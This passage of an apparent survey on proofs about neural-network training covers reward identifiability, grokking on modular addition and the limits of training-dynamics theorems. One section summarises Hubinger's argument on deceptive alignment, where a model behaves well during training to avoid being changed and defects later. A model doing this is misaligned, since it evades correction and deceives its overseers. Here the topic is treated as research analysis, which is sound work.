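Researchers have studied a similar ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer tries to recover an agent's reward function from its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), a reasonable method can find a reward that would produce the observed policy, but that reward may not be the true one. More data doesn't remove the ambiguity, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as the set of all rewards that a method could converge to with infinite data.

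The size of this set depends on how the agent turns rewards into actions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that a policy which uses all the optimal actions determines the reward only up to changes that leave the optimal actions the same. If an agent instead makes mistakes, and makes them less often the more reward they lose, according to a known rule, its policy narrows the reward down further, leaving only two kinds of change undetermined. Potential shaping gives the agent a bonus when it enters certain states and removes it, adjusted for any discounting of later rewards, when the agent leaves them. $S'$-redistribution shifts reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same.

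The second kind is dangerous when the environment changes. Suppose an agent opens a door by pulling a lever, and the door that opens is red or blue with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for either door, and another gives 2 for red and 0 for blue. Pulling the lever has an expected reward of 1 under both, so they lead to the same behaviour, and no amount of observation in this environment can distinguish them. If the agent later gets a separate lever for each door, only the second reward function makes it always choose red.

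All these results assume a model of how the agent uses its reward. Without one, the ambiguity is worse, since an agent that maximises a reward behaves exactly like one that minimises its negative. A proof about weights could in principle show how the network computes its actions as well as which actions it takes. But if the proof first derives the map from inputs to actions, and then infers an objective from that map alone, it loses this advantage, because the second step uses only information that an observer with infinite data would also have.

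### A regression loss and a goal about the world

The premise that a model pursues its objective in new situations is also ambiguous, because "objective" can mean very different things. The in-context loss $L_t$ is a function of the numbers in one sequence and a candidate matrix $\Phi$, and doesn't refer to anything outside the sequence. The fitted $\Phi$ exists only in the layer's activations, the temporary values it computes for one input, so it is gone when the next sequence begins.

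A goal about the world, such as reaching a coin, concerns the results of actions. A system whose goal was to reduce its own prediction errors might arrange to receive sequences that are easy to predict if it could influence its inputs. The theorem of Zheng and colleagues gives no reason to expect this of their layer. Even if its predictions affected which sequences it received later, the layer would go on computing the same $\hat W x_t$, whether those sequences became easier or harder to predict. A proof that the layer takes a gradient step on a regression loss therefore does not identify even a simple version of the goals that worry safety researchers.

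Finding that a larger system uses in-context regression as one step does not reveal the system's goal. A chess program could use in-context regression to predict its opponent's replies whether the program was trying to win or to lose.

The small layer's formula gives its output for every input, so nobody needs an objective to predict what it will do. An objective would be most useful for a large model whose map is too complicated to write down, because it could summarise what the model will do in situations nobody has examined. But rival objectives can give different predictions in those situations, as $J$ and the squared error do when the inputs double.

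### When good behaviour is the strategy

The hardest case for a certificate is a model that behaves well in training to serve another goal, which Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* calls deceptive alignment. Such a model understands that it is being trained, does what its developers want to avoid being changed, and intends to pursue its own goal once it can do so safely. During training, its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of a model that shares the developers' goal. Varying the training levels, which helped with CoinRun, is not enough here because the model knows what the developers want and does it on every level.

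Assuming unlimited training data doesn't help either, because the population loss covers only situations that the training distribution can produce. If none of those situations includes a real opportunity to defect, both models have the same loss. Hubinger concludes that the outcome depends on the inductive biases of training, which this literature also calls implicit bias. Since researchers don't understand these biases well, he makes the argument twice, under different assumptions.

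In the first version, the result depends heavily on the path training takes. A model starts with rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as "go right", and gradually learns more about the world, including how its training works. At some point, its knowledge of what the developers want becomes more accurate than its substitutes. Training could correct the substitutes one by one, or replace them with a reference to whatever the developers want, but Hubinger expects both to take many steps with diminishing returns. Training could instead turn a substitute into a long-term goal. A model with such a goal has a reason to use everything it knows about the developers' wishes, so its performance improves at once. After that, training exerts hardly any pressure to correct the goal, because performance no longer depends on it.

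In the second version, the path hardly matters and training finds the simplest model that fits. An aligned model has to contain a description of the intended goal, or of how to find it, and the description gets longer as the goal gets more complicated. For a deceptive model, almost any simple long-term goal will do. But the deceptive model needs extra computation during use to derive that it should act as if it were aligned. A bias towards fast computation would therefore favour the aligned model. Hubinger doubts that this will help much, because he thinks models chosen for speed generalise badly. His best guess is that training leads to deception by default in both versions.

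An audience member suggested that a deceptive model must be more complex, since it needs its own goal as well as a model of the training process. Hubinger replied that any capable model needs to understand its training, and that deceptive reasoning happens in the activations and adds little to the weights. This answers the objection only if the model already has the reasoning ability and it can be redirected with little added complexity, which the argument assumes.

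Comparing how many goals fit is also a poor guide to what training finds. Far more functions fit a finite training set and fail on new data than fit it and generalise, yet trained networks often generalise. Kawata and colleagues could predict whether their network would learn the shortcut or the induction head because they had calculated the gradient towards each mechanism. Hubinger's claim that a long-term goal is a short step away is also about gradients, but he supports it with an informal comparison of paths.

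He acknowledges much of this. He calls the talk a simplified story, says that his three routes are not exhaustive, and expects real models to be a messy mixture. He also guesses that models trained only to predict text will not be deceptive, because prediction is a simple objective. He doesn't know how strongly training favours deception, which matters a great deal because a weak tendency might be easy to overcome.

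On this argument, a proof about training could still contribute something that tests can't when performance no longer depends on the content of a model's goal. The weights can then change along some direction without changing the loss. In the two-weight network, this direction runs along the curve $uv=1$, and the starting weights determine where on it training stops. Similarly, a deceptive model's final goal would depend on its starting weights and on what it learned before the loss stopped depending on the goal, so only a theorem that follows the weights through training could determine that goal.

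Researchers know what $u$ and $v$ do in the two-weight network, however. To prove the corresponding theorem about a deceptive model, they would first have to say which function of its weights represents its goal and describe the intended goal precisely enough to compare the two. Hubinger makes a less demanding practical recommendation, that researchers study the training process as well as the finished model and intervene early, while the model still has only rough substitutes for a goal and no reason to hide them.

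## Modular addition, where proofs followed reverse engineering

To prove that training gives a network some internal property, theorists have to know which function of the weights to track. For addition modulo $p$, they learned this from researchers who had reverse engineered trained networks. Addition modulo $p$ means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by $p$, just as three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. There are only $p^2$ possible questions and the answers are easy to work out, but it wasn't obvious how a trained network would find them.

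### Adding on a circle

Let $p=7$ and consider 5 + 4 = 9, which leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7. If the numbers 0 to 6 are spaced evenly around a circle, starting at 0°, neighbours are a seventh of a turn apart, or 51.4°. Then 5 sits at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. The two angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. A full turn leads back to the same point on the circle, so this method never has to divide by 7.

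A network gives each candidate answer $c$ a score and picks the highest. For inputs $x$ and $y$, a suitable score is

$$\cos\big(\omega_k(x+y-c)\big),\qquad \omega_k=\frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

It equals 1 for the right answer and is lower for every other. The whole number $k$ is the frequency. With $k=2$, for instance, neighbouring numbers are two sevenths of a turn apart. To get the score, a network can start from the sines and cosines of the separate inputs and combine them with identities such as

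$$\cos\omega(x+y)=\cos\omega x\,\cos\omega y-\sin\omega x\,\sin\omega y$$

For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the scores are:

| Candidate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| $k=2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| $k=3$ | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

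One frequency is enough to find the answer, but for large $p$ the margin is tiny. With $p=113$ and $k=1$, the right answer scores 1 and the candidates next to it score 0.998. Adding several frequencies widens the margin, because different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers. Describing a pattern by sines and cosines is called Fourier analysis, and researchers call weights of this form Fourier features.

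### Memorising first, adding later

Modular addition became a standard test case because of grokking, in which a network gets its training sums right early and other sums only much later. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained a small network on a fifth of the 9,409 sums modulo 97. It got all the training sums right by step 1,000, but reached 99% on the others only at step 33,000. For thousands of steps in between, its test accuracy stayed at about 20%, whereas guessing would give 1%. The network adds the vectors for its two inputs, so it can't distinguish 3 + 8 from 8 + 3. This probably explains the 20%, since about a fifth of the test sums appear in the training set with their inputs swapped.

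Manir and Rupa repeated the run with other random seeds. One network reached 99% at step 22,000, another reached it at step 212,000, and a third had not reached it after 400,000 steps. A certificate for this training procedure would therefore have to allow a large probability of failure or assume a much longer run. Too little or too much weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, prevented grokking.

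In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113 and found that its weights implemented the Fourier method with five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss significantly, whereas removing everything else lowered it by 70%. This is strong evidence that the network used the frequencies found in its weights.

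Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could measure its growth during training. The network memorised the training data during the first 1,400 passes. The Fourier mechanism then formed gradually until about pass 9,400, while the test loss stayed flat. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and the test loss suddenly fell. Nanda and colleagues still couldn't predict when this drop would happen, and they acknowledge that the analysis took significant manual effort.

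### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that small design changes lead to a different algorithm. They compared two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, a standard one and one whose attention was fixed to be the same for every token. Both placed the numbers on circles. The standard transformer added angles, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm.

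The other transformer averaged the two points. The average of the points for $x$ and $y$ lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on $x+y$, so the network can find the sum by determining which line is closest. The lines divide the disc into slices, and Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm. The clock needs to multiply cosines, which attention makes possible, while the pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary feed-forward layers compute easily. Its scores have an extra factor:

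$$\left|\cos\frac{\omega(x-y)}{2}\right|\cos\big(\omega(x+y-c)\big)$$

Both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 equal 2 modulo 7, and the clock gives them identical scores. The pizza with $k=1$ multiplies the scores by 0.90 for 5 + 4 but by only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other on the circle and their average is near the centre, where all the slices meet. Using several circles together can compensate for this. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the pizza network, it got 33% of sums right, compared with 91% when they kept three.

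The pattern of scores can distinguish two algorithms that are both always right. In the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. When the researchers gradually changed the attention from fixed to standard, networks switched from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed attention closer to standard before they switched.

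Most of the networks didn't fit either description well. Among one-layer transformers that got every held-out sum right, only 34% passed a test for circular arrangements of the numbers. With two to four layers, 6% to 12% did. The test was strict, but some of the other networks clearly arranged the numbers differently, along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for later study. A theorem that training produces circles would not apply to them.

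### Cosines in every neuron

Theorists then asked why training produces Fourier features. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) still called a full theoretical understanding of how transformers do modular addition a challenge. Some earlier proofs characterised the best solution under an unusual penalty on the weights, and others assumed infinitely many neurons and a modified loss. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues set out to explain individual neurons trained with an ordinary loss.

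Their network is simpler than a transformer. Each neuron $m$ has an input weight $\theta_m[j]$ and an output weight $\xi_m[j]$ for every number $j$. It adds the input weights for $x$ and $y$, applies an activation function $\sigma$, and contributes to the score of every candidate $c$:

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_m \xi_m[c]\;\sigma\big(\theta_m[x]+\theta_m[y]\big)$$

He and colleagues trained 512 neurons on all 529 sums modulo 23. A memorised table would have fitted these data equally well, so what the network learned depended on implicit bias. The activation was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Although the weights started at random, each neuron ended with two cosine curves of the same frequency:

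$$\theta_m[j]=\alpha\cos(\omega j+\phi),\qquad \xi_m[j]=\beta\cos(\omega j+\psi)$$

The phases $\phi$ and $\psi$ shift the curves sideways, and $\psi$ was always twice $\phi$. Others had already reported both patterns. He et al. added that all 11 frequencies occurred, that the neurons had similar magnitudes $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and that the phases of neurons with the same frequency were spread evenly.

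Trigonometry explains the doubling. If $\sigma$ squares its input and $\psi=2\phi$, a neuron's contribution is proportional to

$$\cos^2\!\frac{\omega(x-y)}{2}\,\Big[\cos\omega(x+y-c)+2\cos(\omega c+2\phi)+\cos\big(\omega(x+y+c)+4\phi\big)\Big]$$

The first term in the bracket is the Fourier score, which peaks in the right place because $\psi = 2\phi$. The other two terms are noise that depends on $\phi$, so they cancel when the network adds up neurons with evenly spread phases. He et al. call this majority voting, because adding up many unreliable neurons gives a reliable total.

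They prove how well it works in an ideal case, where every frequency has the same number of equally strong neurons and the phases balance exactly. The total score is then proportional to

$$-1+\frac p2\,\mathbf 1[c=x+y]+\frac p4\Big(\mathbf 1[c=2x]+\mathbf 1[c=2y]\Big)$$

Here all sums are modulo $p$, and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the right answer, 2, gets a score of 2.5. The candidates 3 and 1, which are 5 + 5 and 4 + 4 modulo 7, get 0.75, and the rest get −1. The higher scores for 3 and 1 come from the squared cosine in front of the bracket, which is similar to the factor in the pizza algorithm. The right answer still has the highest score, and larger weights bring its probability arbitrarily close to 1.

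This is a representation theorem, because it assumes the pattern and derives the outputs. It also assumes a squared activation, but the network was trained with ReLU. He and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with squaring in the trained network, and it still got every sum right. With cubing instead, accuracy fell to 4%, about the same as guessing.

### How one frequency takes over a neuron

The training theorems assume gradient flow on the full table of sums, a squared activation and very small starting weights. While the weights are small, all candidates get nearly the same score. He and colleagues show that, to a good approximation, the neurons then evolve independently, and so do the frequencies within a neuron. Each frequency has its own magnitudes and its own misalignment $\Delta=2\phi-\psi$, which obey

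$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}\approx2p\,\alpha\beta\cos\Delta,\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx p\,\alpha^2\cos\Delta,\qquad \frac{d\Delta}{dt}\approx-p\Big(4\beta+\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\Big)\sin\Delta$$

(The paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its separate equations for $\phi$ and $\psi$ give a plus.) The third equation turns $\Delta$ towards zero from any start except exactly 180°. Once $\Delta$ is below 90°, both magnitudes grow. If they start equal, and $R$ is the factor by which $\beta$ has grown, there is also a conservation law:

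$$R\,(2R^2-1)\sin\Delta=\sin\Delta_{\text{start}}$$

If a neuron starts 90° out of alignment, $\sin\Delta$ falls to 1/14 by the time $\beta$ has doubled, which leaves a misalignment of about 4°. The phases therefore align while the weights are still small enough for the approximation to hold.

Growth also accelerates. In an aligned neuron, $\alpha$ approaches $\sqrt2\,\beta$, and $\beta$ then grows at a rate proportional to its square. If two aligned frequencies start with $\beta$ at 1.0 and 1.1 in some tiny unit, the second reaches 110 when the first reaches 10. He and colleagues compare the starting weights to lottery tickets, since a small initial advantage determines which frequency the neuron ends up with.

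The proofs cover only part of this account. The proof that the phases align and no other frequency emerges applies to neurons that each start with a single frequency. Another result covers neurons that start with many frequencies of equal magnitude. In that case, the frequency with the smallest initial misalignment comes to dominate, with a probability that approaches 1 as $p$ grows. The evidence that a larger starting magnitude also helps a frequency dominate comes from simulations. The even spread of phases is proved only for infinitely many neurons whose phases start evenly spread.

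More importantly for a certificate, the alignment theorems cover training only while the weights are within a constant factor of their starting size. At the end of that period, the network's predictions are still close to guesses. Only experiments show that the same pattern persists until the network can add.

The squared activation is also a compromise. He et al. report that networks with this activation often train unstably because a few well-aligned neurons outgrow the rest. ReLU networks train well, but the theorem about them covers only one gradient update and assumes that $p$ is large and that each neuron already has a single frequency. It shows that part of the update goes to multiples of that frequency, with less going to higher multiples.

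Solving the equations for all of training is difficult even in related problems. Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, study models that fit large arrays of numbers with sums of products. The three-dimensional version of their problem is closely related to modular addition, but their complete solution is for the two-dimensional version, where the array is a matrix.

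### Three stages, by measurement

None of these theorems explains grokking, because they assume training on every possible sum, which leaves no unseen sums for the network to get right later. He et al. studied grokking experimentally, training with weight decay on 75% of the sums modulo 23. They tracked the misalignment, the size of the weights, and how far each neuron had concentrated on one frequency.

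In the first stage, the network memorised the training sums, starting with those that appeared in both orders, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3. By step 1,000, its accuracy on training sums that appeared in only one order had fallen to zero, and it learned these afterwards. When it had memorised all the training sums, at about step 2,200, test accuracy was around 70%, but it was correct only on test sums that reversed a training sum. One frequency already dominated in each neuron, alongside remnants of others.

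During the second stage, which lasted until about step 10,000, the loss still pushed the weights up while weight decay removed the weaker frequencies. The test loss dropped sharply. After that, the training loss was too small to have much effect. Weight decay slowly shrank the weights, and test accuracy gradually approached 100%.

Nanda and colleagues give a different account. Their transformer did not use the final frequencies during memorisation, and its weights were already shrinking while the Fourier mechanism formed. The networks differed in architecture, modulus and amount of training data, so both accounts may be right. But without a theorem, nobody can tell which account would describe another network.

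### Deriving the frequencies from the data

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) object in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* that He and colleagues describe the weights by Fourier frequencies from the start, which assumes that these frequencies matter for modular addition. They try to derive the frequencies from the training data instead.

Their starting point is that, for small weights and a suitable smooth activation, the main part of the gradient depends on the data only through the probability of each combination of second input $y$ and answer $z$, given the first input $x$. In the full table of sums, $z$ is always $x+y$, so for each $x$ these probabilities form a matrix that, apart from a constant factor, shifts a list of $p$ numbers by $x$ places, moving numbers that fall off one end to the other.

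Shifting by two places and then by three has the same effect as shifting by three and then by two, so all these matrices share a set of eigenvectors, which are lists that each matrix only multiplies by a constant. After $p$ single shifts, every list is back where it started, so the constant for a single shift must give 1 when raised to the power $p$. The shared eigenvectors are therefore waves that fit a whole number of times around the circle. Their frequencies are the Fourier frequencies, and the equations for a neuron separate when written in terms of them.

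In the analysis, weight decay sets a time limit inversely proportional to its strength. A frequency can dominate a neuron only if, without decay, it would have grown explosively within that limit. The experiments fit this. With 10% of the training labels replaced at random and no weight decay, the network memorised all the training labels and got no test sums right. A decay of 0.0005 produced good test accuracy and made the network ignore the wrong labels, while 0.001 prevented it from learning.

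Wang and colleagues also compared their simplified equations with real training from the same starting weights, using 50 neurons and $p=7$. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted the right one for 93% of those. Guessing among the three possible frequencies would be right a third of the time, so the equations clearly do better than chance. But the 93% figure comes from only about 25 neurons, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that their approximation holds throughout training.

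Their objection is only partly fair. Any list of $p$ numbers is exactly a sum of Fourier waves, so describing the weights this way assumes nothing about what the network learns. Starting each neuron with a single frequency does assume part of the answer, but the result about competing frequencies doesn't need that assumption. But He and colleagues did know from earlier work that the Fourier description would make the equations manageable.

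A method for finding the right description would be valuable on a task that nobody has reverse-engineered. Wang and colleagues tried theirs on XOR, which compares two numbers digit by digit in binary and writes 1 wherever they differ. For 5 (101) and 3 (011), the result is 6 (110). The shared eigenvectors for XOR are lists of numbers that have the same size but can differ in sign, known as the Hadamard basis, and the strongest neurons in the trained network developed this pattern. The method works here because XOR, like modular addition but unlike many other tasks, leads to matrices that share all their eigenvectors.

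### What the theorists already knew

Reverse engineering supplied much of what the theorems needed. Nanda et al. had found the frequencies by inspecting weights. He et al. plotted the phases, saw that one was double the other, and then proved that gradient flow produces this relation. They adopted the squared activation after finding that it could replace ReLU in a trained network, and their conditions for majority voting idealise what they had measured. Wang et al. could in principle have produced their derivation before any of this work, but it came three years after Nanda et al.'s paper, and they knew which basis they were looking for.

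The proofs also made it possible, at least in the simplified setting, to predict which frequency a neuron will use by looking at the starting weights instead of inspecting the finished network.

All this work studied a task with a known answer and few possible inputs (12,769 for Nanda and colleagues, 529 for He and colleagues), and the methods don't transfer easily even to other arithmetic. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which studies networks trained on other group operations, calls Fourier transforms elegant but specific to modular addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that some modular operations have no known analytical algorithm, which makes the networks that learn them hard to analyse. For most of what a language model does, nobody yet knows which quantity would correspond to $2\phi-\psi$.

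## The idealising assumptions and how far they have been relaxed

The theorems about modular addition needed a squared activation, tiny starting weights and a complete table of sums. All the other proofs about training have needed special conditions too, and a sceptic can turn this into a general argument:

1. Proofs about training dynamics rely on special assumptions.
2. The training of large models violates these assumptions.
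3. The conclusions of the proofs depend on the assumptions.
4. So the conclusions do not transfer to large models.

The first two premises are true, and they are enough to rule out using the present theorems as certificates for large models, because a theorem guarantees nothing where its assumptions fail. The third premise matters for whether a better theorem could exist. Theorists sometimes adopt an assumption only because it makes the equations solvable. The conclusion may then be true without the assumption, and someone may eventually prove that it is. But if the conclusion is false without the assumption, no such proof is possible.

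Relaxing one assumption of a theorem can leave its conclusion unchanged, while relaxing another changes it. In the regression layer of Zhang and colleagues, with one input variable and ten examples per prompt, gradient flow leads to a multiplier of $1/1.2\approx0.83$. The theorem assumes infinitely small training steps, but gradient descent from the prescribed start reaches the same multiplier with any step size below 1. The theorem also assumes normally distributed inputs. If the inputs are instead always 1 or −1, which gives them the same variance, the multiplier becomes 1. The trained layer still takes one step of gradient descent on the prompt's examples, but the step has a different length. The third premise therefore has to be tested separately for each assumption.

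### Attention and the starting weights

Linear attention behaves differently from softmax attention. The softmax layer that Li and colleagues study looks up the matching example, which a linear layer can't do in general, and Lavie and colleagues found that the kind of attention affects how suddenly a network learns to copy previous tokens. Theorists have therefore analysed softmax directly, though usually in a single layer.

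Many proofs also merge the query and key matrices into one. This doesn't change what the layer can compute, but it changes how the layer learns. Suppose a single weight $b$ scales the attention scores, and that early in training the loss pushes it up at a constant rate $g$. Starting from zero, $b$ reaches 1 at time $1/g$. Now let $b=qk$, with separate weights for the query and the key. The chain rule gives

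$$\frac{dq}{dt}=gk,\qquad \frac{dk}{dt}=gq$$

If both factors start at 0.001, their product reaches 1 only at time $6.9/g$, and if both start at zero, they never move. Kawata and colleagues can therefore start their merged matrix at zero, but separate query and key matrices that started at zero would stay at zero. Rewriting the weights can also change where training ends, as in the comparison of the linear and squared models.

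*Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two matrices separate and trains them together with the token embeddings and the output matrix, all from small random weights, in a one-layer softmax transformer. In its data, the next token repeats the current one with a fixed probability and otherwise comes from a fixed distribution in which one token is more common than the rest.

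At first, only the embeddings and the output matrix grow, and the network learns to predict each token with its overall frequency, whatever the prompt. The query and key matrices hardly change because, as in the example with $q$ and $k$, each grows slowly while the other is small. They then grow exponentially, and attention concentrates on the common token. As the embeddings adapt, this concentration weakens. If all the rare tokens are equally frequent, training gets stuck here and the network doesn't learn to tell them apart. If their frequencies differ slightly, training continues and another cycle begins.

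The perfect symmetry that makes such equations manageable can therefore change the result. In Chen and colleagues' work, however, the stages followed from training all the weights at once, rather than being imposed by training one block after another.

### Training attention together with an MLP

Real transformers also contain multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). *Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about a softmax attention layer followed by an MLP. They train the query, key and value matrices and the MLP's hidden weights together, starting from random weights and using a finite sample.

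The network classifies sequences by whether they contain both of two target words. Half the sequences contain both. The others contain only the first, only the second, or neither, in equal numbers. Every sequence also contains one common word, which represents "the".

During a short first phase, attention stays close to its random start and is nearly even. The MLP in effect gives each word a score, and the network adds up the scores. Suppose it gives 2 to each target word, −3 to the common word and 0 to the rest. The total is 1 if both targets occur, −1 if only one does and −3 if neither does, so it is positive only when both occur. The theorem shows that scores of this kind emerge and that the network soon classifies every training sequence correctly, although the loss is still high because the totals are close to zero. In the second phase, the two target words attend more to each other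 and less to the common word, the totals move away from zero, and the loss on both training and new sequences becomes very small.

Attention contributes almost nothing to the first correct answers, so we cannot infer from correct outputs alone that the network has learned to attend from one target word to the other. The proof shows when and why the network learns to do this.

The proof removes several assumptions at once but adds others. The MLP has no activation function, and its output weights stay fixed. No irrelevant word may occur twice in the whole training set, and the number of sequences must grow at least with the square of their length. If we ignore constants and logarithms, training on 100-word sequences would require 10,000 sequences and a vocabulary of about a million words to avoid repetition. Yang and colleagues present the rule against repetition as a simplification for the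 analysis, and it may well be unnecessary, but the theorem as it stands does not apply to ordinary text.

### Proofs about reasoning in several steps

Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call chain of thought. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, prove that a one-layer softmax transformer can learn to use such steps to find paths in trees. Suppose the prompt lists the connections

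1 → 2, 1 → 3, 3 → 4, 3 → 5

and names 1 as the root and 5 as the goal. The path up from the goal is easy, because every node has only one parent. The parent of 5 is 3, and the parent of 3 is 1. The path down is harder, because at the root nothing indicates whether to go to 2 or 3.

The trained network goes up the tree by using the current node as its query and attending to the connection in which that node is the child. It copies this connection into its output, and the parent becomes the next current node. It finds the path down by writing out the path up and then reversing it. This takes two parallel attention heads in the same layer, one to find the next node and one to track the stage and switch direction when the root appears. The theorem shows that gradient descent produces these two roles, and that the trained network also works on trees that were not in the training data.

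Yang and colleagues took the task from experiments by Brinkmann and colleagues on deeper transformers, which had to output the downward path directly. Those networks also worked from the goal back to the root, but did so inside their layers, without writing out the steps. It is encouraging that backward search appears in two very different architectures, but they carry it out differently, so a certificate describing how attention moves from one written step to the next would be false for the deeper network.

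The path-finding proof uses a model with merged query and key matrices and no MLP. For the upward path, it trains only one block of the merged matrix and fixes everything else. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, by Huang, Wen and colleagues, includes an MLP with a smoothed ReLU, again after a single softmax layer with merged query and key matrices. Its network has to follow a value through a series of changes. For example, given $a=-1$, $b=+a$ and $c=-b$, it should write $b=-1$ and then $c=1$.

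After training on problems of a fixed length, this network can solve longer ones, but how much longer depends on the type of change. If the values are positions on a clock face and each change is a rotation, exactly one rotation leads from any position to any other, and the theorem guarantees correct answers on much longer problems. If the changes can be arbitrary permutations, many of them send a given value to the same place, and the theorem guarantees correct answers only on problems longer by a constant factor. Huang and colleagues trained networks on problems of length 5 and found the same contrast between rotations of six values and permutations of five. The range of inputs that a certificate could cover thus depends on the algebra of the task, even when architecture and training method stay the same.

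Proofs about more than one layer are rarer. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network whose number of layers grows with the difficulty of the problem. The network is given a list of numbers, each 1 or −1, and has to learn to output the product of $k$ of them without being told which ones. An earlier theorem shows that when $k$ is a large share of the list and the network learns from answers alone, gradient methods with limited precision do hardly better than guessing unless the number of steps or examples grows faster than any power of the list's length.

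The training data therefore include intermediate products. For $k=8$, they contain the products of four pairs, the two products formed by pairing those, and the answer. In the first stage of training, the network sees all these values and learns to predict each from earlier ones. In each later stage, the researchers blank out another level of products, so the network must compute that level in its hidden layers. After three stages of one gradient step each, a three-layer network gives the answer without writing out the intermediate products. In general, the method needs $\log_2k$ layers and as many stages, and the number of training examples required grows only polynomially with the length of the list.

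Huang and colleagues had to design much of the network for this purpose. Its MLP is a fixed function that turns the average of two inputs into their product, so that an average of 1 or −1 gives 1 and an average of 0 gives −1. Each level can attend only to the levels below it. The merged matrices start at zero, and the training procedure rounds their entries to whole numbers after every step. The intermediate products also give the network most of the algorithm. The third premise clearly holds here, because without this help the conclusion would be false for a broad class of gradient methods. Developers can provide worked steps for some tasks, but not for every computation that a language model learns from text.

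### Finite steps and the edge of stability

Gradient flow assumes infinitely small steps, but training with finite steps can behave quite differently. For the loss $\tfrac12Sx^2$, where the sharpness $S$ is the curvature, each step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta S$. If $S$ is above $2/\eta$, this factor is below −1, so $x$ jumps from one side of the minimum to the other, landing further away each time. For a network with many weights, the sharpness is the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction.

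*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes how, even in successful training, the sharpness typically rises to $2/\eta$ and then stays near it, a regime called the edge of stability. In the paper's example, an image transformer trained with $\eta=0.01$ reached the threshold sharpness of 200 at about step 2,900. The weights began to oscillate and the loss went up. Then the sharpness fell below the threshold again and the oscillations died down. For the rest of training, the sharpness hovered around 200 while the loss fell unevenly. Most of the discrepancy between gradient descent and gradient flow arises in this regime.

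A loss with two weights is enough to explain the recovery:

$$L(x,y)=\tfrac12\,y\,x^2-\tfrac12\,y$$

One example is a loss shaped like a valley, where $x$ is the distance from the floor and $y$ is the position along it. The floor drops as $y$ increases, but the walls get steeper, because the curvature across the valley equals $y$. With $\eta=0.1$, the stability threshold is 20. While $x$ is near zero, every step raises $y$ by 0.05. Once $y$ passes 20, $x$ starts to swing from wall to wall by growing amounts. Each step changes $y$ by $0.05\,(1-x^2)$, so $y$ falls when the swings take $x$ above 1 or below −1. The weights therefore circle around a balance in which $y$ stays at 20 and $x$ alternates between 1 and −1, whereas under gradient flow started on the valley floor, $y$ would grow forever.

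Cohen and colleagues turn this mechanism into a differential equation for the average position $\bar w$ of the oscillating weights, which they call a central flow. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, write it as

$$\frac{d\bar w}{dt}=-\eta\Big[\nabla L(\bar w)+\tfrac12\,\nabla\big\langle H(\bar w),\Sigma\big\rangle\Big]$$

The first term is ordinary gradient flow. In the second, $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and $\Sigma$ describes the size and direction of the oscillations. The brackets denote the sum of the two matrices' entrywise products, so the term penalises curvature in the directions the weights oscillate. The flow must keep the sharpness at or below $2/\eta$, and the weights may oscillate only in directions whose curvature has reached this limit. These requirements determine $\Sigma$. In the valley,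 $y$ then stays at 20 and $x^2$ averages 1.

Central flows accurately predicted the smoothed loss curves of several practical networks under both gradient descent and RMSProp, an optimiser that adjusts each weight's step size based on its recent gradients. Regis and Chewi derive similar equations for Adam and AdamW, and their experiments track the weights through the transition to the edge of stability. They also study a more detailed equation, the rod flow, that follows how the oscillations grow and shrink instead of averaging over these changes.

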